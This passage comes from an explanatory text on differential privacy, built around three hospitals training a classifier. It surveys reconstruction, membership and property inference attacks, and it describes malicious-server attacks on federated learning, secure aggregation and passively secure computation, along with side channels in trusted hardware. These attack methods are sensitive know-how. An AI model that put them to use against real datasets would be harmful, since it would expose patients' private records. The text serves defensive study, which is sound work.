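The guarantee of a DP release does not depend on that guess. Let Z be everything else the attacker has, such as voter rolls, a leaked insurance file, or even the other 59,999 patient records. Whatever the attacker concludes is some function f(M(D), Z) of the classifier and Z. For any fixed Z, computing f is post-processing, so the inequality that holds for the classifier also holds for the conclusion. Z can include a dataset that leaks in 2040, and f can be a better matching program. Z can contain anything, whenever the attacker obtains it, except the random noise, because an attacker who knew the noise could subtract it.

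If the leaked insurance file already lists Ms A's diagnosis, DP cannot take that knowledge back. It limits what the classifier adds.

DP limits what a publisher can release. Netflix could not have released its table of ratings under DP, because a table of true records visibly changes when one subscriber leaves it. It could have released noisy statistics or a recommendation model trained with DP.

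### From two counts to a whole database

Differencing needs only two exact statistics that differ by one person, with no outside dataset. The attacker chose the questions in the example of Mr X, but an attacker can sometimes use figures that are already published. Suppose a hospital publishes its exact number of HIV patients every morning. If Ms A's admission is the only change in its patients between Tuesday's count and Wednesday's, anyone who compares the two learns whether she has HIV.

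Noise hides the difference between the two counts, but an attacker who can repeat the questions can average the noise away. With 100 repetitions at ε = 1 per count and fresh noise each time, the standard deviation of the average difference falls from 2 to 0.2, small enough to tell 0 from 1. DP does not forbid this, but privacy accounting gives the 200 counts a total ε of 200. A system that capped the total ε at 1 would have answered the first count and refused the second.

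An attacker can learn far more from many different questions than from one repeated question. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that a database that answers too many questions too accurately reveals nearly all of its data. In their setting, each of n people has one secret bit, such as whether they have diabetes, and each published count covers some subset of the people. Every count is an approximate equation about the bits. The attacker searches for the bit values that best match all the counts.

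The noise protects the data only if it is large compared with √n. If the attacker's candidate dataset is wrong about a sizeable share of the people, its errors in the two directions mostly cancel on a random subset, but they leave a discrepancy of roughly √n. If the noise is much smaller than that, the attacker can detect the discrepancy and reject the candidate. After enough random subsets, only candidates that are right about almost everyone remain.

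An error of 3 was ample for one diabetes count, but it is far below √n, which is about 245 for the hospitals' 60,000 patients. An attacker with 60,000 such counts, each with an error of that size, could rebuild nearly the whole column of diagnoses. DP prevents this through composition, which accounts for the fact that one patient can affect all 60,000 counts. A total of ε = 1 at δ = 10^-6 (μ ≈ 0.24 in Gaussian DP) then requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about √60,000/0.24, or roughly 1,000, to each count.

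In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) carried out the attack on Diffix, a commercial product from Aircloak that let analysts ask unlimited counting questions about a confidential database. Diffix added noise to every answer, suppressed small counts and blocked several kinds of query, partly to stop people from averaging out the noise by rewording a question. Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 to anyone who could defeat it. Cohen and Nissim collected 3,500 noisy counts about 73 loans in a real bank's records and worked out, without error, which of the loans had a particular status. The noise had a standard deviation of 4, less than √73, which is about 8.5. They knew the clients' identification numbers in advance, but in a simulation they could recover most of those numbers in the same way. Aircloak said that it had fixed the weakness.

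### The 2010 census

The largest demonstration came from the US Census Bureau, which attacked its own published statistics from the 2010 census. It had published more than 150 billion of them, many for single census blocks, which can have as few as one inhabitant. The Bureau had swapped some households' records between places, and it assumed that totals were safer than individual records.

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) took 34 of the 180 sets of tables and searched for lists of people that would produce them. Each entry gave a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. With ages grouped into bands, only one list fitted the tables in 70% of the inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, so an attacker could know from the published tables alone that the reconstruction of those blocks was exact. The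 researchers then matched the lists by block, sex and age to a file with names. For 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from that of the most typical person in their block, the inferred race and ethnicity were 95% accurate.

Statisticians disputed the importance of this attack. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected to an earlier version of the claim. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would assign different identities. The later result answers this objection for blocks where only one reconstruction fits, but not for the rest. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) objects that a real attacker, without the confidential file, could not check whether the inferences were accurate or tell which people were vulnerable. Abowd and colleagues reply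 that a small survey would be enough to check accuracy. An attacker may also not need to reconstruct the whole block. According to *Generate-then-Verify* (2025), even a limited set of published statistics can prove that certain individual records exist.

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues found that it defeated their attack and kept the data accurate enough for drawing voting districts. The alternatives they tested either failed to stop the attack or made the data too inaccurate for that use.

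### Membership and attribute inference

A classifier can reveal who was in its training data, even if no tables are published. Membership inference is the attempt to decide whether a particular record was in that data. The answer can itself be sensitive. If the 60,000 patients all attended a cancer clinic, anyone who learns that Ms A's record was used learns that she has probably had cancer.

The attack works because a model usually fits the examples it trained on better than it fits new ones. In the simplest version, the attacker measures the model's error on Ms A's record and concludes that she was in the training data if the error is low. This test is weak because some records are easy for any model. In the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), the attacker also trains other models on similar data without her record and measures their error on it. If the hospitals' classifier does surprisingly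 well compared with those models, the attacker concludes that her record was in its training data.

In attribute inference, the attacker already knows that a person is in the data and tries to learn a missing detail about them. For example, the attacker may know Ms A's age, sex and postcode and want her diagnosis. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) covers statistics that relate a disease to such known attributes. The census attack was partly attribute inference, with race and ethnicity as the missing details. An attacker with a model trained on the data can fill in each possible diagnosis and see which version of the record the model fits best.

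The average success rate is a poor measure of either attack. An attacker who is certain about 50 patients and can only guess about the rest has done serious harm, even though the average success rate is barely better than chance. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members the attack flags, at a very low false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly flags.

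### What the inequality allows

The limit on the attacker's beliefs follows from the definition in one step. Suppose that the attacker knows all the other records and is unsure only about Ms A's. It sees an output o. By Bayes' rule,

odds that her record is in, after seeing o = odds before × Pr[o | record in] / Pr[o | record out]

The last factor is the ratio that DP caps, so with δ = 0 the odds can rise by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1, a suspicion of 50% (odds of 1 to 1) can rise to at most 73% (odds of 2.72 to 1). *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the same rule for any starting probability λ. The final probability is at most σ(ε + log(λ/(1−λ))), where σ(x) = 1/(1+e^−x).

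With a positive δ, the odds can occasionally rise by more than the cap. For a computation with μ ≈ 0.24, they rise by more than a factor of e in about 2 runs in 100,000. Most runs change the odds much less than the cap allows. If Ms A's record is in the data, an attacker's suspicion of 50% moves to somewhere between 45% and 57% in about two runs out of three.

The limit on membership tests is even more direct. Let S be the set of outputs for which the attack flags Ms A's record. The probability of S with her record in the data is the TPR, and the probability without it is the FPR. The definition then reads

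TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This limit holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) describes it as a trade-off between the two kinds of error an attack can make.

| ε | A 1% suspicion becomes at most | A 50% suspicion becomes at most | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 0.11% |
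| 1 | 2.7% | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 36% | 98% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.97% | no useful limit |

At ε = 8 and an FPR of 0.1%, the formula gives a limit of 298% on the true positive rate, which is meaningless because no rate can exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the records that the attack does not flag gives a limit of 99.97%, which still guarantees almost no protection.

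Suppose the rival tests the 60,000 patients and 60,000 similar people who were never patients. At an FPR of 0.1%, it wrongly flags 60 people on average. At ε = 1 it correctly flags at most 163 on average, so about 73% of its list is correct at best, matching the odds rule. If it instead tests the patients and 6 million people who were never patients, it wrongly flags about 6,000, and less than 3% of its list is correct. A low ε therefore protects people best when the attacker has little reason to suspect them.

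### Attacks on models with a large ε

Many deployed systems have an ε of 7 or more, at which differential privacy guarantees almost no protection. Yet researchers' attacks on such models often fail.

*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) tested attacks on models trained with DP-SGD at ε between 5.7 and 8.9, across four combinations of model and dataset. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best attack reached a true positive rate of 1.2% to 1.5%, compared with 1% for blind guessing. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) reports a similar failure for artificial health records generated with DP at ε = 10. It concludes that ε = 5 is fairly conservative, but bases this on one simple attack against eight records.

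*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) tested attacks on models from a NIST contest that used soybean gene data. Without DP, Bertoli's attack found all the members at a false positive rate (FPR) of 3%. At ε = 200, it found 31% of them at an FPR of 1%, while a simplified version of LiRA found none. At ε = 10, neither attack found any. There were only 13 members, so each one accounts for nearly 8 percentage points.

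Some of this safety exists because a model that has learned almost nothing has almost nothing to leak. When Bertoli simulated ordinary joint training at ε = 10, the model reached between 16% and 47% accuracy on a task with four possible answers, so it had learned little or nothing. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* also reports a heavy loss of accuracy in the protected models.

Researchers explain the rest of the gap in two ways. One is that real attackers are weaker than the attacker in the definition, so people are safer than ε suggests. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that hardly any attacker knows every record but one. It considers an attacker who knows only that the training data is a random half of some larger group. For one standard DP method and some kinds of data, a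 guarantee of ε = 7.5 against the attacker in the definition implies ε = 0.1 against this weaker one, whose success rate can't exceed 52.5%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) also notes that developers don't usually release the intermediate models that the analysis of DP-SGD assumes the attacker can see.

The other explanation is that the attacks are not good enough yet. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, ran several attacks on the same image classifiers trained with DP-SGD. At an FPR of 0.1%, an existing attack that uses only the one trained model had a TPR of 0.65%. Their improved attack reached 2.5%, and LiRA, which needs many extra models, reached 12%. By the inequality (ignoring δ and sampling error), a TPR of 0.65% implies only that the real ε is at least 1.9, while 12% implies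 that it is at least 4.8. Running only the weakest attack would therefore have made the models look much safer than they were.

The records in that test were deliberately mislabelled, which makes a model memorise them, so ordinary records would probably have leaked less. But a model may memorise the record of a patient with a rare combination of illnesses much as it does a mislabelled image. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that with a suitably unusual record, researchers have measured leakage within about 30% of the theoretical ε, in some cases when the attacker saw only the final model. The most vulnerable records can therefore have little protection beyond what the theoretical ε guarantees.

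Modi and colleagues also show that a failed attack is weak evidence of privacy. They added a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious records during training, and the measured ε fell to about zero while the provable ε stayed the same. They conclude that either the filtered method is more private than the theory predicts or the field needs stronger tests. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) gives a reason to suspect that the tests are too weak. In some simple settings, a successful attack needs far more samples from the population than the model trained on, and current attacks may not use all the information available to an attacker with that many samples.

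Both explanations are probably partly right. Most records in most models are safer than a large ε implies, because real attackers know less than the theory assumes. But nobody can say how much safer, and the margin has shrunk whenever somebody built a better attack. In 2019, *Stolen Memories* warned that the practical benefits of DP with a large ε "cannot be taken for granted". The hospitals don't have to settle the question, because at ε = 1 the inequality keeps the TPR below 0.28% at an FPR of 0.1%. A hospital that reported ε = 8 would be relying on its attackers' ignorance, and it could not withdraw its published weights when a better attack appeared.

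### Facts about everyone

All these limits concern the difference that one record makes. They are not meant to limit how much an attacker can learn about a person in total, and they do not. For example, the study of smoking and cancer raised Mr X's premium whether or not he took part.

The same thing happens with noisy counts. Suppose the hospitals use DP to publish that about 1,000 patients take a certain drug and about 900 of them have diabetes. Noise of 2 or 3 hardly changes the ratio, so anyone who knows that Ms A takes the drug can be about 90% sure she has diabetes. *Inferential or Differential* (2012) presents this as a privacy violation that DP allows, and argues that people hand over their data believing the organisation will do everything it can to protect them.

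Under the "leave-one-out" reasoning of Abowd and colleagues, a release violates confidentiality if it lets an attacker infer something about a person that the attacker could not have inferred without that person's record. By this standard, the 90% inference about Ms A is not a violation, because the ratio would be the same without her record. But if someone is the only person of a given race in a census block, the tables would contain nothing about that person without their own answers, so publishing an exact table violates their confidentiality.

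The two standards led to different verdicts on the census. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) describes how Paul Francis guessed people's race and ethnicity from the majority in their block, and found that this worked as well on the DP data as on the old swapped data. Francis argued that such guesses are no breach, since the Bureau intends to publish majorities. Any figure for the share of records that an attacker guesses correctly includes both these guesses and real leaks. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* adds that DP does not control such absolute measures at all, so it does not support a vendor's promise that attackers will guess wrong.

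### Facts about the dataset

A dataset's owner may also want to hide properties of the dataset as a whole. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) gives the example of the proportion of women in the data used to train a smile detector. A rival might want to know what share of the hospitals' patients caught an infection during their stay. Trying to learn such facts from a model or a set of statistics is called property inference or distribution inference. Typically the attacker builds many datasets with one value of the property and many with another, computes the same kind of release from each, and trains a classifier to tell from a release which value its dataset had.

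DP gives almost no protection against an attacker who wants a statistic of the whole dataset, such as the share of people infected. Suppose that share is either 10% or 12% of the 60,000. The two possible datasets differ in at least 1,200 records, so group privacy allows the probability of an output to differ between them by a factor of at least e^1,200. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) says that DP does not mitigate this risk, because it hides the contributions of individual records, and that no defence was known.

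*Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) tested some defences. The attacker had to decide whether 45% or 55% of the records had a certain income property, and succeeded 75% of the time when the statistics were published without protection. Noise designed to hide the property reduced the success rate to nearly 50%, which is what random guessing would achieve. Group DP, with noise scaled to the number of records that would have to change, appeared to be the strongest defence. DP can therefore hide such a property, but only if the publisher specifies it in advance and adds enough noise. Hiding a difference of 1,200 infected patients in a count takes around 1,200 times as much noise as hiding a difference of one.

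### What other people's records reveal

Ms A's brother shares much of her DNA, so if he publishes his genome, he discloses something about hers. The hospitals' guarantee does not protect against this. Similarly, in the attack on Twitter, an attacker could identify a user from what it already knew about the user's contacts.

In "No free lunch in data privacy" (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that this kind of dependence undermines the usual account of DP. Suppose that Ms A lives with nine relatives, all ten are patients, and a disease is so contagious that either all of them have it or none do. The hospitals publish the number of cases at her address with ε = 1, so the noise has scale 1, which is too small to hide the difference between a true count of 0 and one of 10. A published figure of 10 is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely if the family is infected as if it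 is not. An attacker who was 50% sure that Ms A had the disease would become 99.995% sure, although the table above gives 73% as the maximum for ε = 1.

The 73% figure is for an attacker who knows all the other records. The attacker here doesn't know them, and learns about Ms A through nine relatives whose records are correlated with hers. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) confirms that a person's leakage can exceed ε in this way only if the entries are correlated. Medical records often are, because patients share families, infections or workplaces.

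Kifer and Machanavajjhala also defined a stricter standard, "free-lunch privacy", which requires the output to look almost the same for any two datasets, not just neighbours. It holds however the data are correlated, but it leaves almost nothing worth publishing. A diabetes count would need noise of scale 60,000, because the result would have to look almost the same whether everyone was ill or nobody was.

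Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, wrote two blog posts on the dispute in 2016, one of them titled "Lunchtime for data privacy". Defenders of DP reply that it limits the effect of a person's own participation and has never guaranteed that nobody will learn anything about them. The title of *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) sums up this view. If Ms A withdraws her record from the household example, the count is 0 or 9, and a published 9 still raises an attacker's suspicion from 50% to 99.99%, so withdrawing would not have kept her secret.

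Both sides have the arithmetic right, but they disagree over whether to describe ε to patients as a limit on what others can learn about them. Kifer and Machanavajjhala are right to warn against this. A promise of "at most 73%" holds only under an assumption about how records depend on one another, whereas the promise that taking part changes any probability by at most a factor of 2.72, apart from δ, holds without one. The second promise is the relevant one for Ms A, who must decide whether to let the hospitals use her record. It is less useful to a family that wants to keep its illness private, because all ten members would have to refuse.

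The hospitals can better protect such families by choosing a larger unit of protection. If the unit is a household of up to ten people, they must add noise of scale 10 instead of 1 to the count at Ms A's address. A suspicion of 50% about the family then rises to at most 73%, as before, provided the illness did not also spread to the neighbours.

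## Eavesdroppers and servers that see data before noise is added

The passive attackers so far have read only published results. The network provider's employee who listens to the traffic between the hospitals may see the records themselves. Suppose the three hospitals send their 60,000 records to one server, which merges them, trains the classifier with DP-SGD and publishes it. Ms A's record crosses the network before the server clips any gradients or adds noise, so a listener who can read the traffic learns her diagnosis. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.01 would not help her, because the differential privacy inequality covers only M's output.

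An intruder on the server sees all 60,000 records. In the NIST blog post *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, Near and Darais write that DP gives no protection if somebody hacks the server. One reader objected that assuming an unhackable server defeats the purpose of a threat model. NIST replied that it had stated such assumptions so that people could judge whether they were reasonable for a particular system.

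Ordinary security measures can protect the records from outsiders. The hospitals should encrypt the records in transit and verify the server's identity, since an impostor could otherwise collect them. On the server, they can encrypt stored records, restrict and log access, and delete the records after training. These measures do little against the people who run the server, because the server has to decrypt the records to compute gradients.

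Traffic from the server to the hospitals needs less protection. If the server sends out the new weights after each training step, the ε = 1 guarantee still holds against a listener who records them, because the accounting covers every step.

### Sending updates instead of records

In federated learning, participants keep their data. A server sends each of them the current model, they train it on their own records, and they return only the changes (updates), which the server combines into the next model. In *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish training across many phones from training across a few organisations such as hospitals, where one participant may also act as the server. They count the server, the other participants and eavesdroppers as possible attackers.

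An update can reveal the records used to compute it. A neuron in the first layer of a network multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds a constant b. For a single record, the gradient for w is some number g times x, and the gradient for b is g itself. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x, which is the patient's record. An update computed from hundreds of records mixes them together, so this division no longer works, but the update still contains much of their information.

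Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, measured how much an attacker gains from watching such training, and how much more from interfering with it. They ran membership inference on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Randomly guessing whether a picture was in the training data would be right half the time. A participant that saw only the combined updates was right 72.2% of the time, and a server that saw each participant's own updates was right 79.2% of the time.

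The interfering attackers altered the shared model so that it did worse on the picture in question. If another participant's data included that picture, that participant's next round of training abruptly corrected the error. This raised the attack's accuracy to 76.7% when a participant attacked and 82.1% when the server did. The server reached 87.3% when it also isolated its target from the other participants' updates. Most of the server's advantage over guessing therefore came from watching without interfering.

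These experiments added no DP noise, so the figures show what the noise has to prevent. If each hospital had clipped its patients' gradients and added enough noise for ε = 1 before sending anything, an attacker who started with even odds that Ms A was in the data could guess correctly at most about 55% of the time (calculated from μ ≈ 0.24 for the hospitals' run). The limit would also hold for an interfering server, because clipping bounds her influence whatever weights the server sends out.

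### Noise added by each person

The hospitals' original plan uses central DP, in which a trusted curator collects the raw data and adds the noise. Under local DP, each person adds noise before sending anything. The oldest way to do this is to answer a yes-or-no question falsely some of the time.

Suppose each patient's phone reports whether its owner has diabetes, giving the true answer with probability 73.1% and the opposite with probability 26.9%. The ratio of the two probabilities is e, so each report has ε = 1 no matter who reads it. OpenDP, an open-source DP software project, notes that local noise protects data even if someone intercepts it in transit.

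The analyst can still estimate the total. If nobody had diabetes, about 16,136 of the 60,000 phones would answer "yes". Each diabetic patient raises the expected number by 0.462 (73.1% minus 26.9%), so with 4,212 of them it is 18,083. The estimate is the number of "yes" answers minus 16,136, divided by 0.462. Its typical error is 235, compared with 1.4 under central DP.

In general, the error of a count over n people is about 1/ε with central noise and √n/ε with local noise. A curator adds noise once, while local DP adds n independent draws of noise. Their errors partly cancel, so the error of the sum grows with √n, which is 245 here. An error of 235 would be larger than the true count for any disease with only 100 patients. With 60 million people and the same share of diabetics, the local error would be about 7,400 in a count of 4.2 million, or less than 0.2%.

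Local DP therefore suits companies with enormous numbers of users and questions with common answers. Near and Darais give the example of Apple, which used local DP to estimate emoji popularity and got useful results only for the most popular emojis. *SoK* reports that a Google system for collecting usage statistics failed to detect a signal shared by a million users despite billions of reports. Training a model this way is harder still, because if each of the 600 patients in a lot added noise of 5.5C to their own gradient, the noise in the sum would be about 135C instead of 5.5C.

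A malicious server gains little over an honest-but-curious one under local DP, because neither receives the true answer. The malicious server could repeat a question to average the noise away, so the phone has to cap its own total ε. It could also publish a false total. Lying participants can also distort the result, but dishonesty by the server or other patients does not remove the noise Ms A's phone has added.

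### Noise shared among the participants

Distributed DP aims for the accuracy of central noise without a trusted curator. Each participant adds a small share of the noise, too little to protect its own data alone, and a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum.

A common form of secure aggregation uses masks that cancel. Suppose the hospitals have 1,500, 1,700 and 1,012 diabetic patients, and they do all arithmetic modulo 10,000, keeping only the last four digits. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own.

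| Hospital | True count | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,500 | + 6,200 + 3,900 | 1,600 |
| Second | 1,700 | − 6,200 + 8,050 | 3,550 |
| Third | 1,012 | − 3,900 − 8,050 | 9,062 |

Each received number looks random by itself. The three add up to 14,212, and the last four digits give the true total, 4,212. To make the total differentially private, each hospital adds its share of noise to its count before masking it. The hospitals can choose the shares so that their sum has exactly the Laplace distribution a curator would have used.

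| Model | Who adds the noise | Typical error of the count at ε = 1 | Honest-but-curious server | Malicious server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | the server | 1.4 | can read every record | can read every record and leave out the noise |
| Distributed | the participants together | 1.4 | sees only the noisy total | may be able to isolate one participant |
| Local | each patient | 235 | sees only noisy answers | sees only noisy answers, but can publish a false total |

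Distributed noise has a weakness even when everybody follows the protocol, because each hospital knows its own noise and can subtract it from the published sum. In training, three equal shares with a combined standard deviation of 5.5C have a standard deviation of about 3.2C each. If one hospital subtracts its share, the noise protecting the other two hospitals' patients falls to 4.5C, and ε rises from 1 to about 1.2. If two hospitals pool their knowledge, only the third one's 3.2C remains, and ε rises to about 1.8.

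According to *SoK*, if up to t of n participants may collude, each must add noise with variance σ²/(n − t) instead of σ²/n, so that the honest participants' noise is enough on its own. Most of the federated systems it reviews that split the noise among participants omit this correction because the extra noise reduces accuracy. In its tests with 100 participants, of whom 99 might collude, the correction reduced accuracy by up to 70 percentage points.

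### A round full of fake participants

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, showed how a malicious server can defeat secure aggregation and distributed noise together without breaking the cryptography of either. In federated learning, the server usually enrols the participants and picks who takes part in each round. The attacking server enrols devices it secretly controls, then fills a round with one real person and its own devices, which send zeros and add no noise. Secure aggregation then outputs the victim's update with only the victim's share of the noise.

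The guarantee fails here because it assumes that enough honest participants add noise in every round. When the noise is split among 100 participants, one person's share has about a tenth of the promised standard deviation. If the full noise would have given ε = 1 at δ = 10^-6, the victim's share alone gives an ε of about 13, which is too large to offer meaningful protection. The victim can't detect this because participants don't see each other or the noise that others add.

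The server can also alter the model it sends out so that many neurons each respond to only one of the victim's records. This separates records that the update would otherwise mix, and gives the server many noisy copies of the same record to average. In rounds of 50 participants with 20 images each, the server could separate 86.7% of the victim's images when all the other participants were fake. The share fell to 40% when 10 of the 50 participants were real, and to zero when 40 were.

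These percentages count images that the server could separate from the rest, not clear pictures. The average signal in them was less than 2% of the noise. Boenisch and colleagues did obtain recognisable pictures by averaging, but the total noise in those demonstrations was only 0.1C, so low that even an honest round would have had a very large ε. The pictures are therefore weak evidence of how much an attacker could recover from a system designed for ε = 1. However, the loss of the other participants' noise is the same at any setting.

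The attack needs many fake devices, which is expensive but feasible. In one experiment, Google researchers added 189 of their own devices to the live training of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Boenisch and colleagues point out that companies often let two or three employees approve a code change, so a few colluding insiders might be able to run the attack in a handful of rounds.

An earlier attack by Dario Pasquini, Danilo Francati and Giuseppe Ateniese needs no fake participants. The server sends the victim a normal model and everyone else a model that makes their updates zero, so the sum again contains only the victim's update. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) cites this attack and warns that secure aggregation does not guarantee that a server behaves consistently. Distributed noise can still protect the victim, because the other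 participants are real and add their shares of the noise even when their updates are zero.

The three hospitals know one another and can exchange cryptographic keys in person, so a server would struggle to add a fake fourth one. But two dishonest hospitals would already be a majority, while a group of a thousand phones can tolerate hundreds of dishonest ones if their owners plan for it.

### Noise that nobody knows

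Participants can't subtract noise they don't know. Secure multiparty computation can keep the noise hidden from all of them by having several parties generate it jointly in encrypted form. In 2023, Boenisch and colleagues considered such a protocol promising but probably too resource-intensive for the millions of numbers in an update.

*SoK* has since measured the running time for a small neural network of about 90,000 parameters with 100 participants. On a local network, one federated training step took 0.25 seconds when the participants added their own shares of noise and 3.1 seconds when the servers generated it jointly, which *SoK* considers impractical. For the hospitals' 10,000 steps, though, joint generation would mean nearly nine hours of training instead of about 40 minutes. Over the internet, where generating the noise takes about ten times as long, training would take some three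 days. Hospitals that train a small classifier once a year could accept that. Running the entire training under encryption would be too slow even for them. A single lot of 500 records took 1,239 seconds, so 10,000 steps would take 143 days.

Newer protocols also try to withstand cheating while the parties generate the noise. In *Giskard* (2026), a committee generates the noise jointly, and the security proof holds if fewer than a quarter of its members are malicious. A committee of three hospitals could not tolerate any malicious member, and tolerating one would take five members. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) uses three servers that check one another's noise and sums to detect tampering. This suits three hospitals better, provided that no two of them collude.

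In *Distributed HDMM* (2025), a system for publishing statistics, the server decides which combinations of the data to measure. A dishonest choice could increase one person's influence on the result, so each participant computes that influence itself and sets the noise to match. A malicious server can still make the results wrong, but it cannot trick honest participants into adding too little noise.

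### What passively secure computation leaves open

Many joint computation protocols are secure only against passive (honest-but-curious) adversaries. *SoK* found that most systems combining cryptography with DP assume such adversaries because protecting against malicious parties adds overhead. The designers of these systems often argue that a hospital or bank would not risk its reputation by cheating.

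Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) dispute this argument in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, because it works only if somebody would notice the cheating. They studied protocols based on secret sharing, which split each value into random-looking pieces held by different parties, so that no party can read the value from its own piece. Ms A's diabetes bit, 1, might become 3,127, 9,450 and 7,424, which add up to 20,001, or 1 modulo 10,000.

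A party that deviates from such a protocol still can't read the bit, but it can add an error of its choice whenever the parties multiply two shared values. Jagielski and colleagues showed that these errors can reverse the result of a comparison, or shift, shrink or enlarge the gradients. In simulations, they used such changes to corrupt models and make them leak private data, including exact training records, with almost no risk of detection.

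DP-SGD inside a passively secure protocol has the same weak point. Clipping depends on comparing a gradient's length with C. A party that could reverse the comparison could leave Ms A's gradient unclipped, and the noise would then be too small to hide it. The privacy accountant would still calculate ε = 1, although the training no longer had that guarantee.

Protecting against malicious parties does not always take much longer. When three parties jointly generated Gaussian noise over the internet, assuming at most one was dishonest, *SoK* measured 18.6 seconds for the passively secure version and 18.8 seconds for the actively secure one. With two parties, either of whom might cheat, it took 107 seconds. These times cover only generating the noise.

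### Trusted hardware

Google has instead used processors that can isolate a program's memory from the machine's owner. Such a processor can also sign a statement of exactly which program is running, for outsiders to check. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes this as shifting trust from the server's operator to the hardware and to code that outsiders can audit.

Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues built such a system for usage statistics and describe it in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025). Phones encrypt their data and attach a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, itself running on isolated hardware, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. The list is public, so anyone can check that the programs add DP noise before they release results.

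Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, extended the system to training Gboard's language models. Phones now send their training data instead of updates, but the data is encrypted and protected by limits on who can decrypt it. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, an English model trained this way matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. Its privacy budget was three times smaller, which converts to an ε of about 3.7 instead of 6.6 at δ = 10^-6. Part of the gain came from having all the data before training began, which let the program space out each phone's contributions as far as possible.

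The system must also record what the isolated program has already released. Otherwise, an operator could restart a training round repeatedly, receive the same sum with fresh noise each time, and average the noise away. Daly and colleagues have the key service record each release and block a restart from any earlier point. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) instead has randomly chosen participants check the server's record in each round, which reduces the chance of a successful forgery to about one in 100 million. It uses random checks because asking everyone is impractical with huge numbers of phones, but three hospitals could all check every round.

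*Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) shows that isolation is not complete, even in Google's own platform. Encryption hides a message's contents but not its length. In the paper's example, an insider fills a table with fake users who all belong to known groups and watches the size of the encrypted message that one machine sends to another. The message was 190 bytes long if the one real user belonged to a group already in the table, and 217 bytes if the user belonged to a new one. The amount of memory in use can also reveal whether the user's group is new.

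Google's library now pads such messages by a random length chosen with DP, and Bell-Clark and colleagues propose a similar defence for memory use. They list four other side channels as open research, including message timing and the pattern of memory reads and writes. Trusted hardware makes cheating much harder for an operator, but its privacy guarantee depends on the chip as well as the noise.

### Three hospitals with no trusted centre

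If the hospitals trust no central party, each should clip its own patients' gradients and add the full noise of 5.5C before sending anything out. *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2021) calls this inter-silo record-level DP. Everything a hospital sends out satisfies DP for each of its patients, so Ms A has to trust only her own hospital, which already holds her record. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024) notes that this protection holds even if the server and the other hospitals collude.

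The increase in noise is modest because only three parties add noise, compared with 60,000 under local DP. The noise in each training step rises from 5.5C to 9.5C, a factor of √3. The classifier would be about as accurate as one that a trusted curator trained at ε = 0.55, and the diabetes count would have a typical error of 2.4 instead of 1.4. *SoK*'s formula gives the same noise level, because with three hospitals and two possible colluders, each hospital must add the whole variance σ².

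Each hospital also has to choose its own patients at random for each step and keep the choices secret. The noise level of 5.5C was calculated on the assumption that an attacker does not know which steps used Ms A's record. If the server chose the patients, it would know the roughly 100 steps that included her, and the same noise would give an ε of nearly 10. Similarly, the operator of Google's hardware system can see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so Daly and colleagues do not claim any privacy benefit from random sampling.

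The wording of the claim also has to change. In the original plan, the server merged the records of anyone treated at two hospitals. Without a trusted party to do this, such a patient appears in two sets of messages, each at ε = 1, for a total of ε = 2. The ε = 1 guarantee therefore applies to one patient's record at one hospital.

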